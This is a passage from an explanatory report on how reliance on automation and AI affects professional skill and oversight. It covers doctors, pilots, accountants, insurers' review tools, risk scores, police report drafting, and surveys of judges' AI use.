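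Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, offer a closer comparison with Poland, because their doctors also kept using AI for some patients. A Japanese centre installed it in half of its examination rooms and divided patients equally between the two kinds of room. Over three years and 4,712 matched colonoscopies, detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. Doctors who had started with a rate of at least 25% maintained a higher rate there. This counts against the idea that working with AI on some days is enough to make doctors worse on the others. But it was a single centre, and three years of ordinary improvement could again have masked a loss. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, adds that the research team included developers of the AI system. (The editorial also states that the Polish drop was largest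 among less experienced endoscopists. All 19 were veterans.)

A hospital that limits AI to protect doctors' skill also gives up some of the improvement in detection that AI can bring. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) reports on a much larger study of US veterans' hospitals, which received AI in random order. The adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the 42 sites with AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the 97 sites without it. The study did not measure how well doctors at the sites with AI would have done unaided.

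Even on the pessimistic assumption that the Polish drop is real and permanent, a hospital would find adenomas in more patients overall if it used AI in more than about 55% of colonoscopies. Its detection rate would rise by about five percentage points with AI and fall by six without it. The Veterans Health Administration decided to buy the devices for all its facilities, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. On these figures, that would be the right choice even if its doctors became worse at working without the devices, unless they were often unavailable.

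### Flying without the computer

Airlines have decades more experience of automation. On a modern airliner, the autopilot moves the controls, the autothrottle sets the engine power, and a flight management computer follows the planned route and shows the aircraft's position on a map. The flight director displays which way to steer, so a pilot flying by hand can still rely on the computer for navigation.

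Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, used this to separate steering from thinking. According to Inside Science, they put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and removed the automation in stages. With the autopilot off, the pilots steered but followed the computer's directions. With the flight director off as well, they had to work out the directions from their instruments. With everything off, they also had to keep track in their heads of where they were and where to go next.

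The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the mental work, such as tracking their position without a map, deciding the next navigational step and recognising that an instrument had failed. Casner called building and updating the mental picture "flat-out intellectual work". Pilots whose thoughts wandered more often while the automation was flying tended to do worse at this work. This suggests that people may retain such skills by following what the machine is doing, even when they are not doing the task themselves.

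Casner and colleagues tested each pilot at only one point in their career, so they could not show how skilled the same pilots had been earlier. Navigating without a map may also be harder than steering. The finding does fit older research on disused skills in general, which *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* summarises as showing that cognitive skills and those that demand accuracy fade faster than physical ones.

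Pilots can also lose skill at flying by hand. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hörmann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand, using only basic instrument readings. Recent flying practice predicted their performance better than total experience or time since flight school. Long-haul pilots are the main concern because they make only a few flights a month, and those are mostly automated. The study can't fully separate the effects of infrequent flights and automation, and pilots who fly well may also choose to practise more. But it suggests that long experience is a poor substitute for recent practice.

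### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest and left two copilots in charge. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, described what happened next in its final report of July 2012.

Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. Without reliable readings, the autopilot and the automatic control of engine power disconnected, and the aircraft's computers stopped preventing the pilots from flying it too slowly. The crew could have kept the aircraft in level flight by holding a suitable nose angle and engine power until the readings returned, which took about a minute. Instead, the copilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift.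 A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither copilot mentioned it. The captain returned to the cockpit and did not identify the problem either. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and everyone on board died.

The BEA's report suggests that part of the accident is better described as a failure to acquire flying skill than as a loss of it, although people often cite the accident as an example of lost skill. The copilots had received no training in flying by hand at high altitude, or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed there. Automation contributed by making this gap easy to overlook, because pilots almost never fly an airliner by hand at cruising height.

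The crew handled the controls poorly, but recovery became impossible because they did not understand the situation. The aircraft made the situation harder to understand. When the measured speed became very low, the system treated the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. When the copilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. Other crews had met the same fault and kept control, so the accident shows how badly a sudden handover can go, but not how often handovers go badly.

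### Rules on manual practice

In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded to an increase in manual handling errors by encouraging airlines to include more manual flying in training and ordinary flights. Later that year, a working group of government and industry representatives also recommended that pilots have opportunities to practise. Neither recommendation was binding on airlines.

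Nobody appears to have measured whether the FAA's advice on manual flying worked. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* describes a 2016 audit by the Department of Transportation's Inspector General, which found that the FAA had no process to ensure that pilots stayed proficient in manual flight and was poorly placed to find out how often they flew manually. Without that figure, the FAA couldn't tell whether its advice had changed how much pilots practised, let alone how well they flew.

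Some of the rules are binding. A US airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the previous 90 days. This maintains landing skills but does little for the skills that Casner and colleagues found weakest. Since 2019, US airlines have also had to train pilots in simulators to fly by hand after losing reliable airspeed readings, as happened on Air France 447.

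The nuclear industry goes further. A licensed reactor operator in the United States must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every three months, and one who falls short must work 40 hours under supervision before resuming. Every operator also takes an annual operating test, which checks whether they can still do the job and not only whether they have practised.

Pilots who are encouraged to fly manually also face pressure not to. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* reports that some airlines restrict manual flying, and that pilots fear the monitoring systems that flag unusual flight data. A pilot who flies a slightly untidy approach by hand may have to explain it afterwards, and can avoid that risk by leaving the autopilot on. A court that advised its judges to read some files without AI, but evaluated them by how many appeals they closed,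 would create a similar conflict.

### The accountants who lost their software

In 2018, information systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila and his colleagues described a group of accountants who had used an automated accounting system for more than ten years. The system was ordinary software, not AI. When the firm withdrew it, the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks, according to a *Nature* news report republished by Scientific American.

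He and his colleagues explain the loss as a circle of reliance and complacency. Suppose the software calculates how much value a client's machinery loses each year. The results are right, so the accountant stops following how the program reaches them. She has less reason to keep up her knowledge of the rules, and after a while she is less able to tell whether a result is plausible. Because she now finds the task difficult, she relies on the software even more. Her manager sees correct accounts and has no reason to pay for practice. This can happen without anyone being lazy or breaking a rule, and the accountant remains responsible for figures she understands less and less.

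Skills may be lost even without complacency. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* models an organisation that foresees the loss and allows it anyway, because practice costs money and brings little benefit while the automatic checker works. In its numerical example, an organisation with a mediocre checker catches 86.8% of errors in normal operation and 75.0% when the checker first fails. An organisation with an excellent checker catches 99.3% in normal operation but only 21.5% when the checker first fails, because it has stopped paying for routine practice. These figures come from the model's assumptions, not from any real firm, but they show how a sensible budget could lead to the accountants' situation.

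The accounting case is limited as evidence. It concerns one firm, nobody had tested the accountants before the software arrived, and some of the staff may have joined during the ten years after that and never learned the tasks at all. But it is the only one of the three cases in which an employer took the tool away from people who had worked with it for a decade, and short experiments with students and programmers can't reproduce that situation.

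### From cockpits and clinics to the tribunal

The three cases do not show how fast skill decays. The Polish drop appeared within three months, but it may reflect a change of habit or a heavier workload. Pilots and accountants had worked with automation for years before anyone tested them, so their skills could have faded early or late. The aviation research suggests that knowledge and attention are more fragile than trained movements, which is a concern for judges because they have no trained movements to rely on.

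Professionals also seem to be poor at noticing their own loss of skill. In Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?*, 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres without automation. They believed they had kept a high level of skill, but their performance on every manoeuvre was below the standard for a US airline pilot's certificate. The accountants noticed their loss only when the software was gone. Researchers in Poland found the drop in doctors' performance by reviewing past records, which was possible because colonoscopy has a standard measure of success, the adenoma detection rate. Tribunals have no equivalent measure, and they are unlikely to switch off their software for long enough to test how well judges perform without it.

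Some lost skills turn out not to be needed. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, reports that the surgeon Nabil Chehade once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he said, surgeons could deal with many of those complications without opening it. By the same reasoning, a judge who can no longer compile a chronology by hand may never need to. This reasoning doesn't apply to a permitted task that also prepares her for a reserved one, such as reading the file before she questions the claimant.

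None of the three cases matches that situation exactly. Like a judge's work, accounting involves documents, rules and time to look things up, but the tasks the accountants had forgotten usually have right answers. Searching a bowel for adenomas is a little like searching a long file for two medical reports that contradict each other, because both require sustained attention to something easy to miss. However, the Polish doctors did the same task with and without AI, whereas a task-level boundary gives one task to the AI and another to the judge.

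Casner's pilots are probably the closest parallel to a judge who lets a program keep track of the evidence. After relying on the computer to track the aircraft's position, some of the pilots struggled to decide what to do next. The judge might have the same difficulty at the hearing, when the claimant says something unexpected and she has to recall what the family doctor wrote.

Pilots rarely fly by hand and the accountants had stopped doing the tasks altogether, but a judge who follows the rule still assesses credibility every time she hears a disputed appeal. With this regular practice, the skills the rule reserves for her should hold up better than the skills in these cases did, as long as she assesses credibility herself and does not just endorse what the summary implies. Close reading is the skill most at risk, because the boundary lets her hand it over to AI.

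Medicine involves similar professional judgements. *AI-induced deskilling in medicine* (2025), a review, lists clinical judgement and communication with patients among the abilities that AI might erode, but it does not measure a loss. *Augmentation or erosion?*, the review of clinical reasoning published in October 2026, found direct evidence of skill loss after exposure to AI in only one study, the Polish one, where the skill was spotting growths on a screen.

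## Advisory tools in use: when recommendations become decisions

Professionals can stop using their judgement long before they lose the ability to exercise it. Administrative records and press investigations show this happening with several tools that were officially only advisory. They also show cases in which staff kept rejecting the tool's recommendations.

### Poland's profiles for unemployed people

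From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three profiles by how close they seemed to finding work. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, the system used 24 pieces of information, some from an interview in which the clerk matched each answer to a fixed list. The profile determined what help a person could apply for. About two thirds of people went into the second profile, which received the most resources. Another 33%, according to HIIG, a German research institute, went into the third, which was meant for people with serious difficulties such as chronic illness or addiction. In practice, job centres offered them little.

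Formally, the clerk made the final decision and could accept or change the computer's result. Early statistics indicated that clerks changed just under 1 in 100 results. AlgorithmWatch attributes this mainly to lack of time, but also to fear of what supervisors would do if someone later questioned the decision. The software recorded each change and prompted the clerk to type a justification, according to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*.

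Many job centres were dissatisfied with the system despite the low figure. In a government evaluation, 44% said that profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. The figure may also understate how much discretion clerks used, because a clerk could change the score without overriding it by picking a different answer from the list. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) reports that for many clerks the computer was the ultimate decision-maker, but that others sometimes adjusted a profile to suit the person in front of them.

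Poland's audit office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory. In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled against it on the narrower ground that parliament, not the government, should have specified which data it used. The government abolished the system the following year. The court's ruling did not depend on whether a clerk who agrees with a computer 99 times in 100 is still making the decision. The EU's Court of Justice later faced a similar question in SCHUFA.

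### Cigna's batch denials

Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer rejects it on medical grounds. At Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, a system called PxDx compares the procedure a patient received with the diagnosis. If the pair isn't on Cigna's approved list, the system marks the claim for denial and a company doctor signs off on the denial.

ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, obtained internal records showing that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Three doctors accounted for at least 264,000 denials in the first two months of that year. A former Cigna doctor said submitting fifty denials took ten seconds. The company sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many such cases they had cleared.

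Before the system covered these claims, Cigna had been paying many of them unread, because reviewing a small claim can cost more than paying it. In 2014, for example, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It was paying every claim for the test without opening the file, and it expected the change to produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who developed the system, said that it identified claims Cigna had a right to refuse, and that no doctor or nurse reviewed them.

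Some of the denials were wrong. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed one man's vitamin D deficiency, and upheld the refusal on appeal because he had no previously documented deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test. Nobody outside Cigna knows how common such mistakes were, and the company expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system speeds up payment for routine screenings, and it denied that doctors reject claims without examining them. It added that nobody is refused care, because the reviews take place after treatment. In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an algorithm.

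That lawsuit has produced the clearest judicial statement so far about human review that has become a formality. The patients' insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary. Cigna read this as allowing an algorithm to decide as long as a medical director "pushes the button". The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) held that this reading conflicts with the plain language of the plan. The judge added that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly cannot even oversee the algorithm.

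The court assumed the patients' allegations were true, as courts do at that stage, so its ruling did not establish how Cigna's doctors worked. The court also dismissed some claims and found that three of the six plaintiffs had never been through PxDx. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides were still questioning witnesses in August 2026, and the trial was set for November 2027.

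### naviHealth's target of 1%

naviHealth, which the insurance group UnitedHealth bought in 2020, manages care after hospital for Medicare Advantage plans, the privately run version of US public insurance for older and disabled people. Its tool, nH Predict, compares a patient with six million earlier ones and estimates how long they will need to stay in a nursing home. The company's position is that the tool is only a guide. Doctors decide when to stop paying, and they apply Medicare's criteria.

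In 2023, Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT reported on internal documents that gave staff a different message. Their articles appear on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page for the series. Case managers assembled each patient's records, ran the tool, and recommended whether to continue paying. In 2022, naviHealth set them a target of keeping patients' stays within 3% of the predicted length, and in 2023 it tightened the target to less than 1%.

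The target applied to the combined stays of all a manager's patients. If the tool predicted 100 days in total for ten patients, their stays could total 101 days. One manager had 27 patients, one of whom had a predicted stay of 17 days. If all 27 had the same prediction, the total would have been 459 days, and 1% of that is less than five days. A single patient who needed an extra week would then have put the manager over the target unless others left early. The 2023 target also counted patients who soon went back to hospital, so a relapse could improve a manager's figures.

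A company presentation showed that a group of case managers met the target early in 2023 but went over it in the summer. On average, stays closely followed the predictions, though individual stays could have been much longer or shorter than predicted. Former case managers told STAT that doctors refused most of their requests for longer stays. naviHealth dismissed one case manager, Amber Lynch, for filing documents late and missing her goals, including the length-of-stay target.

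The doctors' review was supposed to catch mistakes. When staff complained that one doctor kept overturning their recommendations for more care, a supervisor replied that the doctor "isn't necessarily reading" everything they wrote. naviHealth said it was unaware of such complaints and that it trains its doctors to read all the documents.

UnitedHealth said naviHealth does not use a tool to deny care or give staff incentives to use one that way. A naviHealth spokesperson said the 1% target was based on company-wide data, was one of several measures, and did not apply to any individual patient. The last point is a weak defence, because a manager can only meet a target for the average by changing individual stays. The accounts of pressure come from a handful of former employees, most of them anonymous, but the targets appear in the company's documents.

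Medicare told insurers that from 2024 they could not end payment on the basis of a prediction alone, and that a clinician must first reassess the patient. Patients have also sued UnitedHealth, and their surviving claims concern whether it kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This does not show that the tool caused the increase or how many of the extra denials were wrong. The order requires UnitedHealth to hand over performance reviews and disciplinary records for the staff who made recommendations, which should help to show how it used the target. It does not settle whether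 nH Predict makes coverage decisions. The *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) shows that in August 2026 the two sides were still disputing which defences UnitedHealth could raise.

### RisCanvi in Catalonia's prisons

Catalonia has used a tool called RisCanvi for about fifteen years to estimate the risk that prisoners will reoffend. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* explains that justice professionals make the final parole decision and can disagree with the tool, but that their evaluation seems to match its result in the great majority of cases. The Eticas Foundation's critical review, *RisCanvi, an algorithm to predict whether a prisoner will commit a violent offence*, concludes that staff seem to accept the result by default in most cases.

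Carlos Castillo, a computer scientist who has studied RisCanvi, gives a more favourable account, reporting that it is about as accurate as human experts, makes decisions more consistent and tends to be more lenient than prison officials. *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2024) found that people in an experiment predicted reoffending more accurately with help from a machine-learning version of the tool. Officials' frequent agreement with the tool might therefore be reasonable. But if they would be harsher on their own and nearly always agree with a more lenient tool, it is probably changing some of their judgements, even if for the better.

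There is little evidence about the tool's errors. Eticas cites an official study of 410 prisoners temporarily released in 2010, in which 42.7% of those rated medium or high risk did not reoffend. Nobody can observe whether the prisoners who were not released would have reoffended. According to Euronews (2024), the psychologist Antonio Andrés Pueyo objects that the tool has changed substantially since the period Eticas studied, and now distinguishes between types of reoffending. A later audit by the Spanish firm Dribia, which had access to the justice ministry's data, found no serious bias by age, gender or nationality, but found that the tool failed to recognise the risk from prisoners under 30 who had been violent in prison.

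A comparison between staff and scores also leaves out prisoners who have no current score. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reports that 79% of the Catalan prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022 had no valid assessment at the time, either because nobody had carried one out or because it was more than six months old.

### What a low override rate can mean

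A low override rate fits an excellent tool as well as it fits an idle reviewer. Suppose that a tool makes 1,000 recommendations, each of them either right or wrong, and that staff override ten:

| | Accurate tool, careful reviewer | Weaker tool, reviewer who seldom looks | Weaker tool, reviewer who overrides at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 10 | 10 | 1 |
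| Right recommendations overridden | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Wrong final decisions | 0 | 90 | 108 |

The careful reviewer removes every error, while the random one makes the results slightly worse than the tool alone would produce. All three reviewers override the tool at the same rate as the Polish clerks.

To tell them apart, an organisation needs to know how many of the *accepted* recommendations were wrong. It could have independent experts decide a random sample of those cases again without seeing the tool's answer. Appeals are a poor substitute because few people make them. naviHealth told STAT that it did not know even its own denial rates.

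This method works only when there is a right answer, which a credibility finding or a parole decision may not have. In those cases, researchers can still compare how often professionals accept the tool's result with how often they would have reached it on their own. If Polish clerks accepted the computer's profile 99 times in 100 but would have chosen it 98 times working alone, its influence was small. If they would have chosen it only 70 times, it changed about 29 decisions. Schroeder and colleagues measured this kind of gap in their experiment with suggested labels.

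Records of time spent and files opened can show sooner that no review took place. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so Cigna's figure is strong evidence that there was no individual review, however accurate the list was. But these records cannot prove that a review did take place, because someone can have a file open for ten minutes without thinking about it.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

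A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, produced some of the missing evidence. Staff there who answer calls about possible child abuse decide which calls to investigate. A tool uses public records to estimate the risk to the child and shows staff a score from 1 to 20. By default, staff investigate the calls with the highest scores, and they need a supervisor's approval not to.

For a time, the system calculated some scores wrongly. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores and compared them with the ones staff saw. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Staff had no warning of the fault, but they had the caller's account and could look at the family's records.

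This is much better evidence of real judgement than any override rate, because staff disproportionately overrode the mistaken scores. But they did not catch every mistaken score, and a score counted as mistaken if it differed from what the model should have calculated, whether or not it was accurate about the child. A faulty input may also be easier to notice than a mistake the model makes when it is working properly.

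### Kentucky's judges return to old habits

Kentucky judges kept control over bail decisions in a way that legislators had not wanted. A 2011 state law required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. It made release without a money payment the default for defendants with a low or moderate score, but judges could depart from the default by giving a reason.

*Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) studied more than a million criminal cases in Kentucky, where a 2011 law made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions. The law considerably changed how judges set bail at first, but it only slightly increased the number of defendants released before trial, and that increase shrank as judges returned to their earlier habits. Missed court dates and crimes by released defendants also rose slightly.

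A task-level boundary that reserved bail decisions for judges would have held in Kentucky. It is unclear whether that was good for defendants, because the judges may have known things that the score left out, or they may have gone back to what was familiar. A high override rate is therefore as hard to interpret as a low one. Kentucky also shows that requiring people to give reasons for departing from a tool's recommendation doesn't always make them more likely to follow it. Polish clerks had to justify their departures too, but they had supervisors to worry about, while judges' independence protects them from most such pressure.

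### AI-drafted police reports

A boundary on AI use can also fail when users widen it. In April 2024, Axon, which makes police body cameras, launched Draft One. The tool turns a camera's audio into a draft report for the officer to correct and sign. By default, it excluded arrests and felonies so that departments could begin with minor incidents, but each department could change this setting.

Some police departments soon used the tool much more broadly. The Associated Press reported in August 2024 that police in Oklahoma City used it only for minor incidents that did not lead to an arrest, while officers in Fort Collins, Colorado, and Lafayette, Indiana, could use it for any kind of case. These differences between departments show how little a supplier's default restrains a customer who wants broader use, but they are not evidence that any one department relaxed its limit over time. Broader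 use also raises the stakes, because an arrest report may influence the decision to charge someone and, months later, the officer's own memory when she gives evidence.

Under California's Senate Bill 524, in force since January 2026, police who write a report with AI must disclose this in the report and name the program. The officer must sign to confirm that she has reviewed the report and that its facts are true. The department must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the final report, along with a record of who used the program and which recordings it drew on. The law does not limit the kinds of incident for which police may use AI.

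Officers could easily sign without reading, as Cigna's doctors did, so the duty to keep drafts is more useful. In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, criticised Draft One for not saving its original drafts, which made it impossible to see what an officer had changed. With both versions and the recording, a defence lawyer or auditor can check whether officers corrected the mistakes that mattered. An unchanged draft would still be ambiguous, for the same reason that a low override rate is.

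### Targets, caseload, defaults and blame

Reporters and lawyers look for failures, so these cases cannot show how often people treat an advisory tool's recommendations as decisions. They are more useful for showing what leads people to do this.

naviHealth measured staff on how closely patients' stays matched the tool's prediction. A speed target can also push staff to follow a tool, even if the target doesn't mention it, because agreeing is usually quicker than disagreeing. Cigna timed its doctors even on cases they were supposed to examine individually. An article republished by PNHP, a doctors' campaign group, describes internal dashboards from 2022 that listed four minutes for a request to approve treatment in advance. Doctors complained to a colleague that they could not do the job well in that time.

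Unlike a target, a heavy caseload can lead staff to defer to a tool without anyone wanting them to. The naviHealth manager with 27 patients had 40 in one recent week, and said it was impossible to process everything correctly. Polish clerks were also short of time. Judges at a tribunal with a growing backlog could come to defer to a tool even if the tribunal sincerely told them to check everything.

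Defaults can make it easier to accept a recommendation than to reject it. In Poland, the computer's profile of a jobseeker stood unless a clerk changed it and explained why. At Cigna, claims reached the doctor already marked for refusal. A commit-first rule, which requires professionals to record their own judgement before seeing the tool's, makes agreeing with the tool take about as much effort as disagreeing.

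A clerk who departs from the score and turns out to be wrong is more exposed to blame than one who follows it, because she has only her own judgement to point to. If a prisoner whom the tool rated high risk reoffends after release, people will also ask who ignored the warning, whereas hardly anyone will learn of a prisoner who was held needlessly. naviHealth's managers faced similar pressure when patients appealed. Lynch said her supervisor told her she had too many appeals, so a patient's challenge to a denial counted against the employee instead of prompting a second look at the prediction.

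These pressures strengthen one another. A judge with time to spare might write a paragraph explaining why she rejected an AI's list of inconsistencies. If she had six more appeals that day and a manager who reviewed every departure from the AI's advice, she would need to be very sure the list was wrong before rejecting it.

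## What professionals report, and incidents in courts

Cigna and naviHealth had records of how staff used their tools because they supplied the tools and measured the staff. Judges mostly choose for themselves whether to use AI, and few courts keep comparable records. Evidence of how judges use AI comes from surveys and from the occasional court order whose errors become public.

### A random sample of US federal judges

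Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, emailed a questionnaire in December 2025 to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 federal judges on their list. Of the 112 who replied, 61.6% had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their work, but only 22.4% used one weekly or daily. The most widely used was the AI research feature of the legal database Westlaw (38.4%), followed by ChatGPT (28.6%).

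| Task | Judges who use AI for it |
|---|---|
| Legal research | 30.0% |
| Reviewing documents | 15.5% |
| Drafting documents not filed in cases, such as letters | 7.3% |
| Editing documents not filed in cases | 4.5% |
| Informing decisions | 4.5% |
| Editing orders, opinions and other filed documents | 2.7% |
| Drafting orders, opinions and other filed documents | 1.8% |
| Making decisions | 1.8% |

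The last figure represents two judges out of 110, who may have handed decisions to AI or ticked the wrong box. Of the 56 judges who answered that they didn't use AI in their work, 15 had just reported using one of the listed tools for it, three of them weekly. The 15 may not have thought of a research feature inside Westlaw as AI.

Thirty-three judges used AI for legal research, but only five said that it informed their decisions. This is also odd, because research on a case normally does inform the decision. Many of the others were presumably thinking of something more direct, such as asking a chatbot who should win. The survey could therefore count only the influence that judges recognised.

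Jaitley and colleagues give a margin of error of nine percentage points, which accounts for chance in drawing the sample but not for differences between judges who replied and judges who didn't. The true share of AI users in the sample would be 14% if none of the 390 judges who didn't reply used AI, and 91% if all of them did. Neither extreme is plausible, but it isn't clear whether the published figure is too high or too low. Judges who were enthusiastic about AI may have been more likely to reply, while those who had used it for something controversial had a reason not to. The researchers promised confidentiality but collected email addresses.

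The questionnaire's timing may also have affected the responses. It went out about six weeks after two federal judges admitted that AI had caused errors in their orders. One respondent cited such incidents as the reason for not exploring AI further.

About 40% of the judges also said others in their chambers used AI for legal research, while 45% said nobody else there used AI at all. Several wrote that they didn't know.

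### The lines judges draw in their own chambers

A third of the judges permit people in their chambers to use AI, including 7.4% who encourage it. Another 20.4% formally prohibit it, 17.6% discourage it without a formal prohibition, and 24.1% have no official policy. (The rest have no staff.)

These categories are less distinct than they look. One judge permits and encourages AI but forbids using it to generate orders, opinions or communications. Another formally prohibits AI but lets clerks use it for research in Westlaw. A third has no official policy but allows the Westlaw and Lexis products for research and not for drafting. All three draw much the same boundary between tasks, but the results list them as permissive, prohibitive and undecided.

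The limits the judges set on using AI to decide cases closely match the federal courts' interim guidance. One judge who permits AI described the rule for chambers as "We make the decision. We write the opinions." Many judges are stricter about AI drafting than the guidance, which leaves decisions about such tasks to each court.

The English judiciary favours AI for summaries over research, but research was the American judges' most common use, and fewer than one in ten used AI to summarise. One reason may be that Westlaw links its answers to real cases, which makes them easier to check. Several American judges therefore restrict AI by supplier as well as by task, allowing it only inside Westlaw or Lexis.

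Their caution about summaries may be justified. One judge had heard from a colleague whose AI summary of a transcript included a witness who never testified. Another worried about missing a nuance that would have been obvious to someone doing the work themselves, which is close to Bainbridge's point about preparation.

Some judges reserve research and analysis for themselves and their clerks, who they say need regular practice to keep those skills. One was willing to let AI propose alternative conclusions, but only after chambers had reached an answer. Quebec's optional checklist contains nearly the same commit-first rule.

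### Developers and other employees

Software developers accept more from AI than these judges do. In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked developers at Microsoft where they wanted AI to play the biggest role in their work and what they did not want it to handle. They sorted 1,535 answers from 448 people by the most autonomy the person would give AI on a task. In 74% of the answers, the developer would let AI do no more than produce work that takes effect only after the developer approves it. In another 10%, AI could go ahead unless the developer stopped it, and in 16% it could act with little or no human involvement.

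For coding, testing and running systems, the typical developer would let AI do the work but wanted to approve the result. This resembles South Carolina's rule on AI-drafted court orders. For design, planning, mentoring and communication, the typical developer wanted only suggestions. Developers, too, set different limits for different tasks, and they keep more control where the work depends on judgement about people or is hard to reverse. They let AI do the most in testing and quality checks, where mistakes are relatively easy to catch.

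Developers' reasons for accepting or refusing AI help only partly match the principles behind official rules. Developers who felt more accountable for a task were less willing to let AI produce the work, which fits those principles. But they also kept tasks they enjoyed and identified with, and whether a judge enjoys legal research doesn't matter to a claimant. They were more willing to let AI make the decisions in tasks they found mentally demanding. If judges feel the same, they will be most tempted to let AI decide in difficult cases, where the American guidance recommends the most caution. However, these associations are modest, and mental effort is different from a heavy caseload.

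Respondents with more AI experience also accepted more AI autonomy. This could be an early sign that boundaries are eroding, or people who trust AI may use it more. A one-time survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

Of the 8,000 developers who received the survey, 1,193 (14.9%) replied. Choudhuri and colleagues excluded 412 of them for giving no substantive answer to the open questions, and others for incomplete or careless replies, which left 5.6% of those invited. Developers with no particular boundaries on AI use were probably the most likely to write "n/a", so the results may make developers' boundaries look firmer than they are. All the respondents also worked for one company that promotes AI, which may bias the results in the opposite direction.

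Employees do not always keep to limits on AI use. The University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), the workplace study that ICML's researchers cited, surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries in the winter of 2024–25. Its findings about work are based on the more than 32,000 respondents who were workers, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*. TechInformed reports that 58% of employees used AI intentionally and that nearly half admitted using it in ways that broke company policy. If "nearly half" refers only to those who used AI, that is a little over a quarter of all employees.

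Few people admit to breaches they haven't committed, so the figure is more likely to be too low than too high. But the breaches included uploading sensitive information to public tools such as ChatGPT, which breaks a rule about data regardless of the task. The study is therefore weak evidence of how many employees used AI for work that their employer had reserved for people.

### Two withdrawn orders

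On 30 June 2025, Judge Julien Neals's court in New Jersey issued an opinion in a securities case involving the company CorMedix. *Judges Called Out for Nonfactual Rulings Admit to Use of AI* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that the opinion contained made-up quotations from court decisions. On 20 July, Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity programmes in public schools and colleges, in an order that also contained errors. Defence lawyers raised the problems in both cases on 22 July. Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to both judges in October, and they replied through the Administrative Office of the United States Courts.

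Neals (2025) explained that a law student interning in his chambers had used ChatGPT for legal research. The chambers prohibited generative AI in researching or drafting opinions, but Neals had communicated the ban only verbally. The intern's use of ChatGPT was undisclosed and also broke the law school's strict policy.

In Mississippi, a law clerk used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to bring together public information from the court's docket, the official record of a case. Wingate's (2025) letter mentions no chambers rule about AI at the time.

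Both chambers had a multi-stage review procedure that included citation-checking software. Each judge said that an early draft went onto the docket without this review. The letters don't include an explanation of who docketed the drafts or whether the judges had read them. The procedure might well have caught the errors, but someone had to remember to use it, and a draft could become an order without it.

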